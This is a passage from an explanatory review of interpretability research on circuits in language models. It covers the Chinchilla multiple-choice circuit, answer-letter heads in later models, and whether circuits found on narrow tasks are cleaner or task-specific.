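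To find where the correct letter heads get their information, the researchers used path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another. Six heads most strongly influenced where the correct letter heads attend. Three of these, which the researchers named content gatherers, attend from the final token to the end of the correct option's text. The most prominent is head 18 of layer 24, which has a small direct effect but a very large total effect. The content gatherers sometimes divide their attention between options, perhaps when the model's prediction is uncertain.

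On this account, the content gatherers carry information about the right option to the final token, and the correct letter heads use it to find the letter. The researchers traced the other input to the correct letter heads, the identity of each letter, to a diffuse set of MLP blocks, with different heads relying on different blocks. They did not establish how the content gatherers single out the right option, but speculated that these heads match a compressed version of the question against each option. Any differences between sociology and physics would presumably arise at that step or earlier, in the part of the computation that the study did not explain.

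### Four letters in three dimensions

The researchers were most interested in the correct letter heads because these seemed to follow a general rule. The final token supplies a query vector, each earlier token supplies a key vector, and the head attends more to tokens whose keys have a larger dot product with the query. A third vector, the value, determines what the head copies.

The researchers collected these vectors from 1,024 prompts and split each query and key into its average over the dataset and a deviation from that average, *q* = *q̄* + *q*′ and *k* = *k̄* + *k*′. The dot product then has four terms:

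q · k = q̄ · k̄ + q′ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ + q′ · k′.

Only the last term contained significant information about which letter was correct. The researchers applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Three directions captured about 65 to 80% of the variance in the queries and keys. Within these three dimensions, the keys of head 62 in layer 40 formed four tight clusters, one for each letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries were more scattered, but for each correct answer they pointed towards the matching cluster. When the researchers replaced the full queries and keys with their three-dimensional versions, the heads worked just as well.

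The number three is less surprising than it sounds, because the centres of any four clusters fit into three dimensions. The more informative result is that the remaining 20 to 35% of the variance made no difference to performance. This finding comes from prompts in which the labels were always A, B, C and D.

### Changing the labels

The researchers guessed that the three dimensions encode a feature such as "Nth item in a list". If so, the "correct letter" heads should work with any labels. To test this, they changed the prompt format and patched in the heads' attention patterns, computed once from the full queries and keys and once from the three-dimensional versions.

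Replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference, and neither did removing the opening sentence. The three-dimensional version performed noticeably worse with random capital letters such as O, E, B and P in place of A, B, C and D, but it still recovered a third to a half of the loss. These dimensions therefore encode some information that applies to other letters and some that is specific to A, B, C and D.

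When the options were labelled 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing, and the researchers noticed informally that these heads paid almost no attention to the numbers. This result is hard to interpret because Chinchilla could not do the task well with numbers even without any intervention. The experiment therefore does not show how a model that handles numbered options well would do it. The prompts also changed in more than the choice of labels. Chinchilla's tokenizer treats "(1)" as a single token, so the researchers had to label the options "1:" and reword the ending, and they also counted answers such as "one".

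The key and query vectors may explain why random letters worked only in part. When the labels changed, these vectors mostly pointed in roughly the same directions as before, but they lay closer to the average. A signal for "second item" was still present but weaker.

The researchers summarised the correct letter heads in a few lines of pseudocode that find the number of the correct item, locate the label with that number and raise the logit of the label's token. They called the names in this code correct only "to a first approximation". The code doesn't show, for example, how the heads would respond to options labelled 1, 2, C and D. The researchers concluded that code-like descriptions may suit a coarse account of a circuit, but that a detailed account probably has to use the linear algebra.

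Nanda, a co-author but not a main contributor, described the project as a "many month manual slog". He guessed that circuits are this messy in models of all sizes, in which case researchers could study the problem faster in small ones. The result only partly meets the usual standards for a clean circuit. The list of components is short and recovers most of the performance on the chosen subjects, but nobody could fully describe in words what the most important heads compute.

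### The other 51 subjects

All the label experiments used questions from the same six subjects. Neither the main text nor the appendices compare these subjects with the other 51. The researchers assumed that strong subjects make the circuit easier to identify. This may be right, but they did not test it by looking for a circuit on all of MMLU or on six weak subjects. They also did not test whether the 45 components recover the model's performance on the other subjects.

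The synthetic questions come closest to a test on other material. Lieberum and colleagues report finding "largely" the same components on these questions as on MMLU, including the same correct letter heads and amplification heads. Matching "concent" to "concent" involves no school subject, so this would suggest that the components serve the multiple-choice format in general rather than the six subjects. They would then probably also operate in other subjects that Chinchilla answers well. But the paper does not show the data, so readers cannot check how large the overlap was or which components differed.

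Even a complete overlap would only be evidence about how the model selects the letter. The synthetic questions require no knowledge, and the researchers had also excluded knowledge retrieval from their analysis of MMLU. A model could use entirely different components to retrieve facts about law and chemistry and still use the same heads to output "C".

Some subjects may also complicate the letter step. In an online discussion of MMLU's moral scenarios, one participant noted that the Chinchilla study had used subjects with high accuracy and said that moral scenarios seemed different. Each moral scenarios question describes two situations, and the options are combinations such as "Wrong, Not wrong". The participant argued that these options have no meaning of their own, so the model seems to need a second mapping or reasoning step. It would have to judge both situations, find the matching combination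 and then find its letter. This is a hunch, not an experimental result, but researchers could use moral scenarios to look for a difference. Only people with access to Chinchilla could do this with that model, because DeepMind never released it.

### What later studies of multiple choice found

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues criticised the Chinchilla study for covering one task and one closed model. They used three open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and drew 1,000 test questions from MMLU without restricting the subjects. They added 1,000 questions from HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which the model picks the best ending for a passage, and 105 colour questions like those in MIB.

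In their main patching experiment, they moved the right answer to a different position in the list, then copied the final token's activations from one version of the question to the other, layer by layer. In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, layer 24 was decisive for both the colour questions and HellaSwag, and on HellaSwag a single attention head in that layer was responsible. For MMLU they used a different technique, which converts the vector at each layer into logits as if it were the final one. The layers that raised the right letter's logit were largely the same in all three datasets, even though the model's accuracy varied a lot between them. In those layers, only one to four of the 32 heads noticeably favoured any of the letters.

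These results support the idea that a model selects answer letters in much the same way whatever the question is about. But Wiegreffe and colleagues analysed only questions that the models answered correctly, and averaged over all of MMLU. If the model handled moral scenarios differently, those questions would have little effect on an average over 57 subjects.

The newer models also handled unusual labels better. When the options were labeled with random letters such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, then switched abruptly to the right letters at layer 29. This did not happen with numbers. Chinchilla's trouble with numbered options therefore does not extend to language models in general.

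Several other studies have looked for heads that do the same job in more than one dataset. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) describes "select-and-copy" heads, which attend to the line break after the right option. Setting all these heads to zero in LLaMA3.1-8B reduced its accuracy on multiple-choice questions to near chance. For models that also take images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) picked out heads that attend strongly to the option labels on one set of visual questions and applied them to another. In both sets, the models were more accurate with the kinds of label that these heads focused on more sharply. This correlation does not establish that the heads cause the difference in accuracy.

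Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of this kind in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. They gave four models factual questions together with a misleading argument and looked for the attention heads that made the models change their answers. In each model, one or two heads had most of the effect. They then patched every head in each model on 500 pairs of prompts from BBQ, a test of social bias. In each pair, one prompt has extra information that justifies changing the answer from "cannot be determined" to a particular person. The head they had already identified ranked first of 1,024 in Llama-3 8B and first of 768 in Gemma-3 12B. Patching that head alone changed the answer to the right one in 45% of the pairs for Llama and 47% for Gemma. In Qwen3 4B, the two heads identified earlier ranked first and third of 1,152, but patching them changed only 6% and 1% of the answers.

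These heads differ from Chinchilla's correct letter heads because they attend to the end of an option's text rather than its letter. Sun and colleagues consider them closer to the content gatherers, which the Chinchilla study examined only briefly. They found that the same heads can matter for two quite different sets of questions, but they did not compare school subjects either.

Mueller and colleagues had proposed that a model first finds the position of the right option in the list and then looks up the label at that position. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) tested this idea on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's activations, on school science questions from ARC Easy. A probe could already identify the winning option with high accuracy at the line break after the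 last option, before the word "Answer" appeared.

They then shuffled the letters but left the options in the same order. At that line break, the probe still found the position of the winning option but could no longer predict its letter. Near the end of the prompt, it predicted the letter but not the position. The models thus appear to select an option first and attach a letter to it later. Patching supports only part of this account. Changing the probed information at the earlier line break had a negligible effect on the output, whereas changing it at the final open bracket had a large one. The experiment therefore does not establish that the models use the early signal in the form the probe detects.

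Wong and colleagues warn that studies of the final token may miss a choice the model has already made. The 45 components of Chinchilla's circuit all act at the final token. If the model answers law and biology questions in different ways, the two computations may already have converged by then, and the circuit would look the same for both subjects.

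## Why would a narrower task give a cleaner circuit, and does it?

Lieberum and colleagues expected Chinchilla's circuit to be easier to identify on the subjects it answered best, but they did not say why. Three arguments support this expectation: a narrow dataset may contain fewer mechanisms for the search to average together, questions that the model answers well may give a stronger signal, and similar inputs may activate fewer of the model's overlapping features at once. These would be three different improvements, but researchers use the word "clean" for all of them.

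### Four meanings of "clean"

A circuit can be called clean because it is small, faithful, consistent across examples or describable in words. It can have some of these properties without the others. The full model is perfectly faithful to itself but as large as a circuit can be. Chinchilla's circuit was small, but it was neither consistent across prompts nor fully describable in words.

In models of up to 4 billion parameters, Li and Subramani found a trade-off between consistency and specificity (how much more a circuit matters for its own task than for other tasks). They think the trade-off might disappear in larger models, which may have room for circuits that are both stable and distinct.

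### Averaging over several mechanisms

Circuit discovery averages each connection's score over the dataset, so a mechanism's influence on the result depends on how many examples use it. Suppose that a dataset has 100 examples. In 90 of them the model relies on connection A, which scores 0.10, while connection B scores 0. In the other 10 it relies on B, which scores 0.50, while A scores 0. The averages are

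A: (90 × 0.10) / 100 = 0.09

B: (10 × 0.50) / 100 = 0.05.

A cut-off of 0.06 keeps A and drops B, even though B determines the output on the examples that need it and scores five times as high on them as A does on the rest. The usual test would not reveal the omission, because test examples come from the same source and only about one in ten would need B. If the circuit failed completely on those and worked fully on the rest, its faithfulness would be about 90%, above the 80% that researchers usually aim for.

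Lowering the cut-off to 0.04 brings B back, along with every other connection that averages between 0.04 and 0.06, including some that matter little on any example. With a mixed dataset, researchers therefore have to choose between a small circuit that misses the rarer mechanism and a larger one that includes it. If they analysed the 10 examples separately, B would average 0.50 and easily pass the cut-off. On this argument, narrowing the task should give circuits that are smaller for the same faithfulness, and easier to describe because each contains one mechanism.

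The argument works only if the subset separates the mechanisms. If every subject contained the same 90-to-10 mixture of mechanisms, keeping six of the 57 subjects would leave the averages unchanged. Exam writers chose MMLU's subjects for people, and a model's mechanisms may instead vary with, for example, the wording of the question or the position of the answer.

### Accuracy and noise

Choosing questions that the model answers well should make an important connection easier to distinguish from random error. Suppose that a connection scores 0.10 on average for questions the model answers reliably and 0 on average for questions it answers at chance. The connection's overall average is 0.10 if the model answers every question reliably, but 0.06 if it answers only 60% of them reliably and the rest at chance. If individual scores vary by the same amount in both cases, the random error in the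 average is also the same for a given number of examples. A researcher would therefore need (1/0.6)², or about 2.8, times as many examples in the second case to detect the connection as clearly.

Easy questions therefore reduce the number of examples needed, which mattered for the Chinchilla study because it averaged over only 128 prompts. A larger dataset could serve the same purpose, but it would not solve the averaging problem, because 10,000 examples with a 90-to-10 mixture give the same averages as 100 examples with that mixture.

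Weak performance also makes circuits harder to evaluate. Rai and colleagues measured how much a circuit's faithfulness score changes with the choice of test prompts alone. They drew two random resamples from 200 test prompts, computed the same circuit's faithfulness on each, and repeated this 2,000 times. They defined the noise floor as the 95th percentile of the differences between the two scores. For addition in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered at least 96.8% of the questions correctly, the noise floor was 1.3 to 3.1 percentage points.

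They had far more trouble with entity binding, which requires the model to track which object is where. A typical prompt places the medicine in box D and the rose in box C, and the model must then complete a sentence about what box D contains with "medicine". In one version, colours replaced the letters, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered only 57% of the questions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between the two objects at random. The empty circuit scored almost the same as the full model, so the faithfulness formula divided by nearly zero and the noise floor rose to about 122 points. The researchers excluded the comparison that used this version.

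Accuracy is only a rough guide to noise, however. Llama's accuracy on the versions of entity binding was between 89% and nearly 100%, but its noise floors there were 9.3 to 12.9 points, several times those for addition. A researcher who selects subjects by accuracy alone could therefore end up with a noisy set.

### Overlapping features

The third argument is that narrow inputs should make individual components easier to describe, because fewer unrelated features are active at once. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a word being a name or a number being even. Many researchers think that language models represent more features than they have neurons by having each neuron take part in several, which they call superposition. For example, a neuron might respond both to even numbers and to legal French. On a dataset of sums, it would respond only to even numbers,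 so a researcher could give it a simple label.

The same reasoning also supports an objection, because the neuron still has its other role. Christopher Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, raised this objection in a comment on the Alignment Forum. He expects any circuit studied in a real language model to share components with many other circuits. These other circuits may become active on a broader range of inputs, and the explanation may then be misleading.

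Olah saw this happen in his own work. In Anthropic's early days, he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at their behavior on arithmetic expressions. He saw patterns immediately and began to piece together an explanation, but when he went back to the full range of training text, "the story fell apart". The components he had labelled also did other things, which were often their main function. He calls the investigation very casual and gives no figures, so it illustrates the risk but doesn't show how common it is.

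A label can also be wrong in a less serious way. Olah imagines a neuron that appears to detect golden retrievers but turns out to detect floppy ears on several breeds of dog. The neuron still has one role, and testing it on broader inputs only corrects the description. He worries more about a neuron that appears to detect multiples of seven but mostly does something unrelated, and responds more strongly when doing so. He thinks circuit analysis can tolerate a little overlap between roles, as long as researchers have found the component's main one. A narrow dataset cannot show whether they have, because it lacks the inputs that would reveal another role.

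How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Olah wants to know whether models will be safe on unfamiliar inputs, and he compares two ways of describing a mixture of proteins. A list of which proteins block which others holds only for observed mixtures, while a table of how strongly each protein binds also predicts the behavior of new ones. An explanation based on narrow inputs may likewise hold only for those inputs. He might even prefer to study a toy model trained on the narrow task, since the explanation would then cover everything the model was trained to do, although it might reveal little about real language models. He grants that narrowing lets researchers make a lot of progress on the kind of understanding it provides.

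The objection applies to some kinds of cleanness more than others. If the model can still add after researchers ablate everything outside a circuit, the circuit is faithful on those sums, whatever else its components do. Those other roles do not change the circuit's size either. But the verbal description may fail on broader inputs, because a label such as "even-number neuron" implies that the neuron does the same thing on all inputs.

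### Mixing two tasks on purpose

Rai and colleagues came closest to testing the averaging argument directly. They built broad datasets by mixing pairs of tasks that they had reason to think the model handles differently, rather than by narrowing a broad task. The tasks were addition, entity binding, indirect object identification and sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeating list of names. For each pair, they made three datasets of 600 examples: one for each task alone and one split evenly between the two. They used EAP-IG, the gradient-based scoring method, to find a circuit for each dataset, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested every circuit on 200 new examples of each task separately.

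The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each cell shows a circuit's faithfulness on the first task of the pair, then on the second.

| Pair of tasks | Circuit from first task | Circuit from second task | Circuit from mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, entity binding | 0.92, −0.17 | 0.12, 0.60 | 0.92, 0.70 |
| Addition, indirect objects | 0.92, 0.04 | 0.15, 1.06 | 0.92, 0.84 |
| Addition, sequences | 0.92, 0.34 | 0.55, 0.74 | 0.90, 0.73 |
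| Entity binding, indirect objects | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.29, 1.06 | 0.75, 0.86 |
| Entity binding, sequences | 0.60, 0.02 | −0.12, 0.74 | 0.79, 0.81 |
| Indirect objects, sequences | 1.06, 0.50 | 0.27, 0.74 | 0.94, 0.78 |

In the first row, the addition circuit does worse on entity binding than no circuit at all, and the entity-binding circuit recovers almost none of the model's performance on addition. The circuit from the mixture matches the addition circuit on addition and scores higher than the entity-binding circuit on entity binding (0.70 versus 0.60), although it came from half as many examples of each task. Given the noise floors for entity binding, that difference could be noise, but the mixtures scored higher than the entity-binding circuit in all three pairs that included this task.

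The mixed circuit could have worked for both tasks by capturing a general mechanism that they share. To check, the researchers sorted its edges by whether they also appeared in the two dedicated circuits. For addition and entity binding, 28% appeared in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit was largely a combination of the other two. Across all the pairs, models, scoring methods and proportions they tried, 88 to 99% of the mixed circuit's edges appeared in at least one of the dedicated circuits.

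A broader task can therefore merge mechanisms without lowering faithfulness. In GPT-2 small, for example, the circuit for sequences scored −0.47 on indirect objects, while the circuit from the mixture scored 0.63 on both tasks. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect that it covered two tasks. Ablating every edge directly gave the same pattern for this pair, so the pattern does not depend on gradient estimates.

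A circuit found on a mixture of two tasks does not always preserve both mechanisms. When the researchers used plain edge attribution patching, the simpler gradient method, the mixture of addition and entity binding produced a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding. This circuit still contained 73% of the edges in the entity-binding circuit, so losing the other 27%, perhaps together with their interactions, was enough to disable entity binding. The method reproduced the main pattern in seven of the nine task pairs the researchers tried. Addition and entity binding was one exception. In the other, the two dedicated circuits already worked partly on each other's tasks.

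Unequal mixtures are closer to the invented example with connections A and B. The researchers varied the proportions in steps of 10 percentage points. In GPT-2, when indirect-object examples made up 30% of the data, the mixture's circuit was 88% as faithful on that task as the task's own circuit, and at 40% it matched it. In Llama, with EAP-IG, faithfulness on both tasks stayed close to that of their own circuits across the mixtures between the two extremes. A minority mechanism can survive averaging better than the invented example suggests. Rai and colleagues still warn that circuit discovery may recover only part of a mechanism that a small subset of examples uses.

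Part of the reason may be that keeping 5% of the edges makes for a large circuit. Llama has roughly a million edges in this graph, so each circuit contains about 50,000. Even a GPT-2 small circuit contains about 1,600, compared with the 68 edges that Conmy and colleagues kept for one task. In circuits this large, an edge with a modest average can still be included. A much smaller circuit might have to leave out one of the mechanisms.

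The experiment supports the idea that narrow datasets keep mechanisms separate, but not that they produce more faithful circuits. It does not test whether the separate circuits are easier to describe, because the researchers did not try to explain either kind of circuit in words. The mixtures are also artificial. Addition and entity binding are obviously different tasks, whereas a real benchmark may mix mechanisms that no one knows to separate. Rai and colleagues also found differences between versions of a single task, so the problem may arise without deliberate mixing.

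### Does a narrower task need a smaller circuit?

Every circuit in the mixing experiment had the same number of edges, so the experiment could not show whether narrow tasks need fewer. It does suggest that the fixed size was too large for addition. The mixed circuit contained only 43% of the addition circuit's edges (28% plus 15%), yet both circuits had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition. More than half of the addition circuit's edges therefore appear to be unnecessary, at least when other edges replace them.

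To compare circuit sizes, researchers would have to fix the faithfulness and let the number of edges vary. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) did this for a different purpose. It first gave each task a circuit with 2.5% of the edges in Qwen3-8B, then used the smallest circuit whose faithfulness on its own task exceeded 0.85. At the fixed size, the circuit for the SPELL-M task also did reasonably well on mathematics. The smaller circuit chosen by faithfulness did less well, probably because the larger one had included edges that SPELL-M did not need. Overall, the separation between arithmetic and language circuits became clearer.

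A fixed size can therefore make circuits look more alike than they need to be. But this comparison was between different tasks, not between broad and narrow versions of one task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* says that the effect of changing only the inputs, with the same task, model and method, is largely unexamined. No published study seems to have widened a task step by step and measured the smallest faithful circuit at each step. The claim that narrowing a task makes its circuit smaller rests on the averaging argument and has little direct evidence.

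### Arithmetic as a collection of heuristics

Even a very narrow task may not have a simple circuit. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four-token prompts such as "226 – 68 =". They used only numbers that the model represents as single tokens, left out worked examples, and kept only questions the model answered correctly. A person could solve all of these problems with the written methods taught in school, so the task seems ideal for finding an algorithm.

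The result looked clean at the level of attention heads and MLP blocks. In Llama3-8B, a few heads copied information about the numbers and the operator to the final token, where MLP blocks in the middle and later layers produced the answer. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

The researchers then looked inside the MLP blocks. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and the block adds these vectors together in proportion to how active the neurons are:

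output = Σₙ (activation of neuron *n*) × (output vector of neuron *n*).

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. Many of them responded to simple patterns in the numbers. One neuron in layer 24 was highly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output vector raised the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to a property of one of the two numbers, such as being even. Nikankin and colleagues call such rules heuristics and the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

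Such rules could give an exact answer without any procedure for subtraction. Suppose, for example, that one neuron raises the logits of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the right answer to 226 – 68, gets a higher logit from all three. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, and each adds only a little.

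To test this account, the researchers used an automated procedure to sort neurons into types of heuristic. It matched a neuron to a heuristic if the prompts that most activated the neuron overlapped enough with those the heuristic should cover. The procedure classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator. This figure depends partly on the researchers' choice of categories and on an overlap threshold of 0.6, so the neurons may match their heuristics only loosely.

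The ablations provide stronger evidence. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the prompts that fit the heuristic by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and usually reduced it less on other prompts. The remaining heuristics presumably kept accuracy from falling further. Removing neurons from all the heuristics relevant to a particular prompt reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number from unrelated heuristics.

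The circuit for arithmetic is therefore clean only in some respects. It is highly faithful, and most of its important neurons can be described briefly. But describing the whole circuit takes a long list of rules, and different sums depend on different neurons. Nikankin and colleagues also caution that they studied models that put several digits into one token. A model that handles each digit separately might be able to use something closer to the method taught in school.

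They also compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong, which bears on the practice of discarding wrong answers. On average, more heuristic neurons were relevant to the wrong prompts, but together these neurons raised the right answer's logit slightly less. In this sample, the errors seem to have come from the usual mechanism being too weak rather than absent. Discarding errors may strengthen the signal, but it does not necessarily remove a different mechanism.

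Narrowing arithmetic further does not lead to a single algorithm either. About 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it, so the researchers analysed the four operators separately, and they still found many heuristics within each. If a researcher kept only subtractions with results between 150 and 180, the neuron for that range would be active on every prompt. Ablating it by substituting its average over those prompts would barely change its activation, so the neuron would look unimportant even though the model used it on all of them.

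## Is a circuit found on a narrow task specific to that task?

A circuit found on a set of sums can be small and faithful without being specific to addition. If researchers find the same components when they analyse science questions or sentences about Mary and John, then finding them for addition reveals little about how the model adds. A drop in accuracy on sums after ablating the circuit doesn't show that it is specific to addition, because ablating a component that the model needs for every task would also lower that accuracy.

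Li and Subramani measured how often the same parts recur across examples of a task (consistency) and how much more a circuit matters for its own task than for others (specificity). They did this for circuits made of whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and for circuits made of individual neurons.

### Measuring consistency and specificity

Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, the colour questions from MIB, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. They used five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-4B. They scored 1,000 examples per task with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP changes the rules for computing the gradient so that its estimates come closer to the results of real patching.

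Instead of averaging the scores over the dataset, Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for every example, usually the top 10% of components or neurons. The task's circuit then consists of everything that appears in at least a share *P* of the individual circuits, usually 50%. Reuse is the average fraction of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

reuse@P = (1/n) · Σᵢ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|.

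Here *n* is the number of examples, *Cᵢ* is the circuit for example *i*, and *S* is the task's circuit. If an example's circuit has 24 components and 18 of them appear in at least half of the examples' circuits, that example contributes 0.75.

Components can recur without doing anything important, so the researchers also ablated each task's circuit by setting its activations to zero. Any model gets worse when it loses parts. They therefore compared the result with a capacity-matched control, a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of heads and MLP blocks:

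necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model.

The control rules out the possibility that accuracy fell only because of how much of the model was missing. Matching the two types of component separately matters because an MLP block does far more of the model's work than a single head. But a component that every task depends on would still score high on necessity. The specificity gap addresses this:

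gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other tasks B,

where Δ(A, B) is the loss of accuracy on task A, in percentage points, when the researchers ablate the circuit for task B. Suppose that ablating the addition circuit costs 60 points on addition, and ablating the other five circuits costs 55 points on average. The gap is 5. The model needs its addition circuit in order to add, but it needs the other circuits almost as much.

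### Opposite results for components and neurons

Under EAP-IG, the median reuse was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. Even 3.9% is more than chance, since practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 examples if each example used a random tenth of the neurons. But most neurons that matter for one sum or sentence do not matter for most of the others.

The result for specificity was the opposite. The table gives averages over the five models and six tasks. For the last column, Li and Subramani repeated the test with a gentler ablation, replacing each activation with its average over the corrupted prompts instead of with zero.

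| Circuit | Necessity | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The component circuits from EAP-IG matter a great deal, but about equally for every task. The RelP figure of 5.4 comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which have gaps of about 13 points, while the other three models are within about a point of zero. The figure is also harder to interpret because ablating the RelP circuits does only slightly more damage than ablating the random sets. The two methods often selected quite different components, but neurons were much more task-specific than components under both methods.

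The overlap between circuits fits this pattern. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG circuits for any two tasks overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00. The circuits for Boolean logic and indirect objects were identical, although the first task is to evaluate expressions such as "true and (false or true)" and the second is to supply a name. Neuron circuits for different tasks overlapped by at most 0.19, except for the two ARC tasks (0.35 to 0.56), which come from the same exam.

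Zero ablation also removes information common to every prompt, and losing that could harm any task. Mean ablation preserves much of this information, yet the gap for EAP-IG components hardly changed, so losing it does not seem to explain these results.

### Why the same MLP blocks keep turning up

Circuits for different tasks overlap partly because EAP-IG selects mostly MLP blocks, and Gemma 2 2B has few of them. Only 26 of the model's 234 components are MLP blocks, and they fill nearly all 24 places in a 10% circuit. Any two sets of 22 blocks drawn from those 26 must share at least 18, so their overlap is at least 18/26, or 0.69, whatever the tasks are. There are also too few MLP blocks outside the circuit for the control to match the ones inside it.

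A second difficulty is that ablating a circuit this large may disable the model altogether. In the first version of their study, which used plain edge attribution patching and did not analyse neurons, Li and Subramani reported that ablating the addition circuit of Llama-3.2-3B lowered accuracy on addition by 99%, and that ablating the other tasks' circuits lowered it by 99% on average. When both kinds of ablation remove nearly all accuracy, the gap between their effects has to be close to zero, even if the addition circuit contains a small part that only addition needs.

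To look for task-specific parts, the researchers took pairs of tasks, split their circuits into components that belonged to both and components that belonged to only one, and ablated each group separately. In the Llama and Qwen models, a little under half of the components in a pair were shared, so more than half could have been task-specific. Yet on every task except addition, ablating the shared components did the most damage. Ablating the components found only in one task's circuit usually harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more. The components exclusive to addition accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so the near-zero gap for the whole addition circuit had hidden a task-specific part.

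The six circuits found in Llama-3.2-3B had 17 components in common, including 14 MLP blocks, half of the model's MLP blocks. The researchers suggest that these blocks do work that any later computation depends on, such as retrieving stored knowledge or converting tokens into a more useful form, but they did not analyse the blocks individually.

The three shared heads were examined on 16 prompts per task. One, in layer 4, attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which usually means that a head is idle. Another, in layer 15, attends to the tokens that carry the content of the problem. It gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition, 47% to the truth values in Boolean logic and 47% to the names in the indirect-object sentences. A researcher who studied only addition could reasonably but wrongly conclude that this head's role in the model is specific to digits.

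The training history of a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, gives another reason not to treat consistency as evidence of a mechanism for the task. Li and Subramani measured component reuse at ten points in its training, with the stricter requirement that a component appear in 95% of the examples. Reuse was highest near the beginning, at 44 to 67% depending on the task. At that stage the model was close to chance on addition, the ARC questions and the colour questions, so the reused components cannot have been a working circuit for those tasks.

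### Shared parts as general machinery

Li and Subramani point out that treating overlap as a fault in the method assumes that tasks should have separate circuits. A model might instead learn a limited number of operations, such as finding an earlier word and copying it, and use them wherever they help. A circuit shared by two tasks would then be an accurate result, and the shared operation would be worth studying in its own right.

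The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023). The paper compares how GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small, performs indirect object identification and a task about coloured objects. A prompt in the second task lists, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. The wording is very different from the sentences about Mary and John, but in both tasks the model has to choose one of several words from the prompt and copy it.

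The two circuits were similar. In both, some heads detect a repeated word and later heads copy the answer. Between these steps, "inhibition" heads in the names circuit respond to the repetition by steering the copying heads away from the repeated name, whereas other heads in the colours circuit respond by pointing the copying heads towards the right object. Of the 32 heads that appeared in at least one circuit, 25 (78%) appeared in both. The researchers patched only attention heads, so MLP blocks cannot have inflated this overlap.

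They also used the comparison to make a prediction. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours listed, but it picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active on these prompts but spread their attention across right and wrong colours. The researchers forced these three heads, and one more that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and no correct answer became wrong. The copying heads also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the circuit for names predicts. This is not a practical way to improve a model, because it requires knowing which colours are wrong, but it shows that the heads work together in the same way on both kinds of prompt, which overlap alone could not establish.

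Li and Subramani object that studies like this one do not check whether the shared components are needed for every task. Merullo and colleagues partly answer this by noting that the published circuit for Greater-Than, the task about years, shares essentially no heads with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that attention heads can be more task-specific than MLP blocks.

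Other researchers have found shared circuitry among more obviously related tasks. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) compared sequences of digits, number words and months. In both GPT-2 small and Llama-2-7B, they identified a shared sub-circuit that detects members of a sequence and predicts the next one.

Tasks can also share components just because their answers look alike. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected attention heads on symbolic prompts and found that they also had an effect on prompts in ordinary language. Both kinds of prompt called for "yes" or "no", so the heads might have been combining evidence or only producing the answer word. In Li and Subramani's study, the component circuits for the colour questions and the ARC questions overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86 under RelP. The same doubt applies there,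 because all of these questions are answered with a letter.

### Combining circuits for string operations

If circuits are reusable parts, it should be possible to combine them. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) tried this with a small model of 58 million parameters, trained only to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. These included copying a string, repeating it, reversing it and "echo", which adds a second copy of the last symbol. They found a circuit for each operation by learning which individual activations could be replaced with their averages without changing the model's output. The circuits kept between 13% and 39% of the activations.

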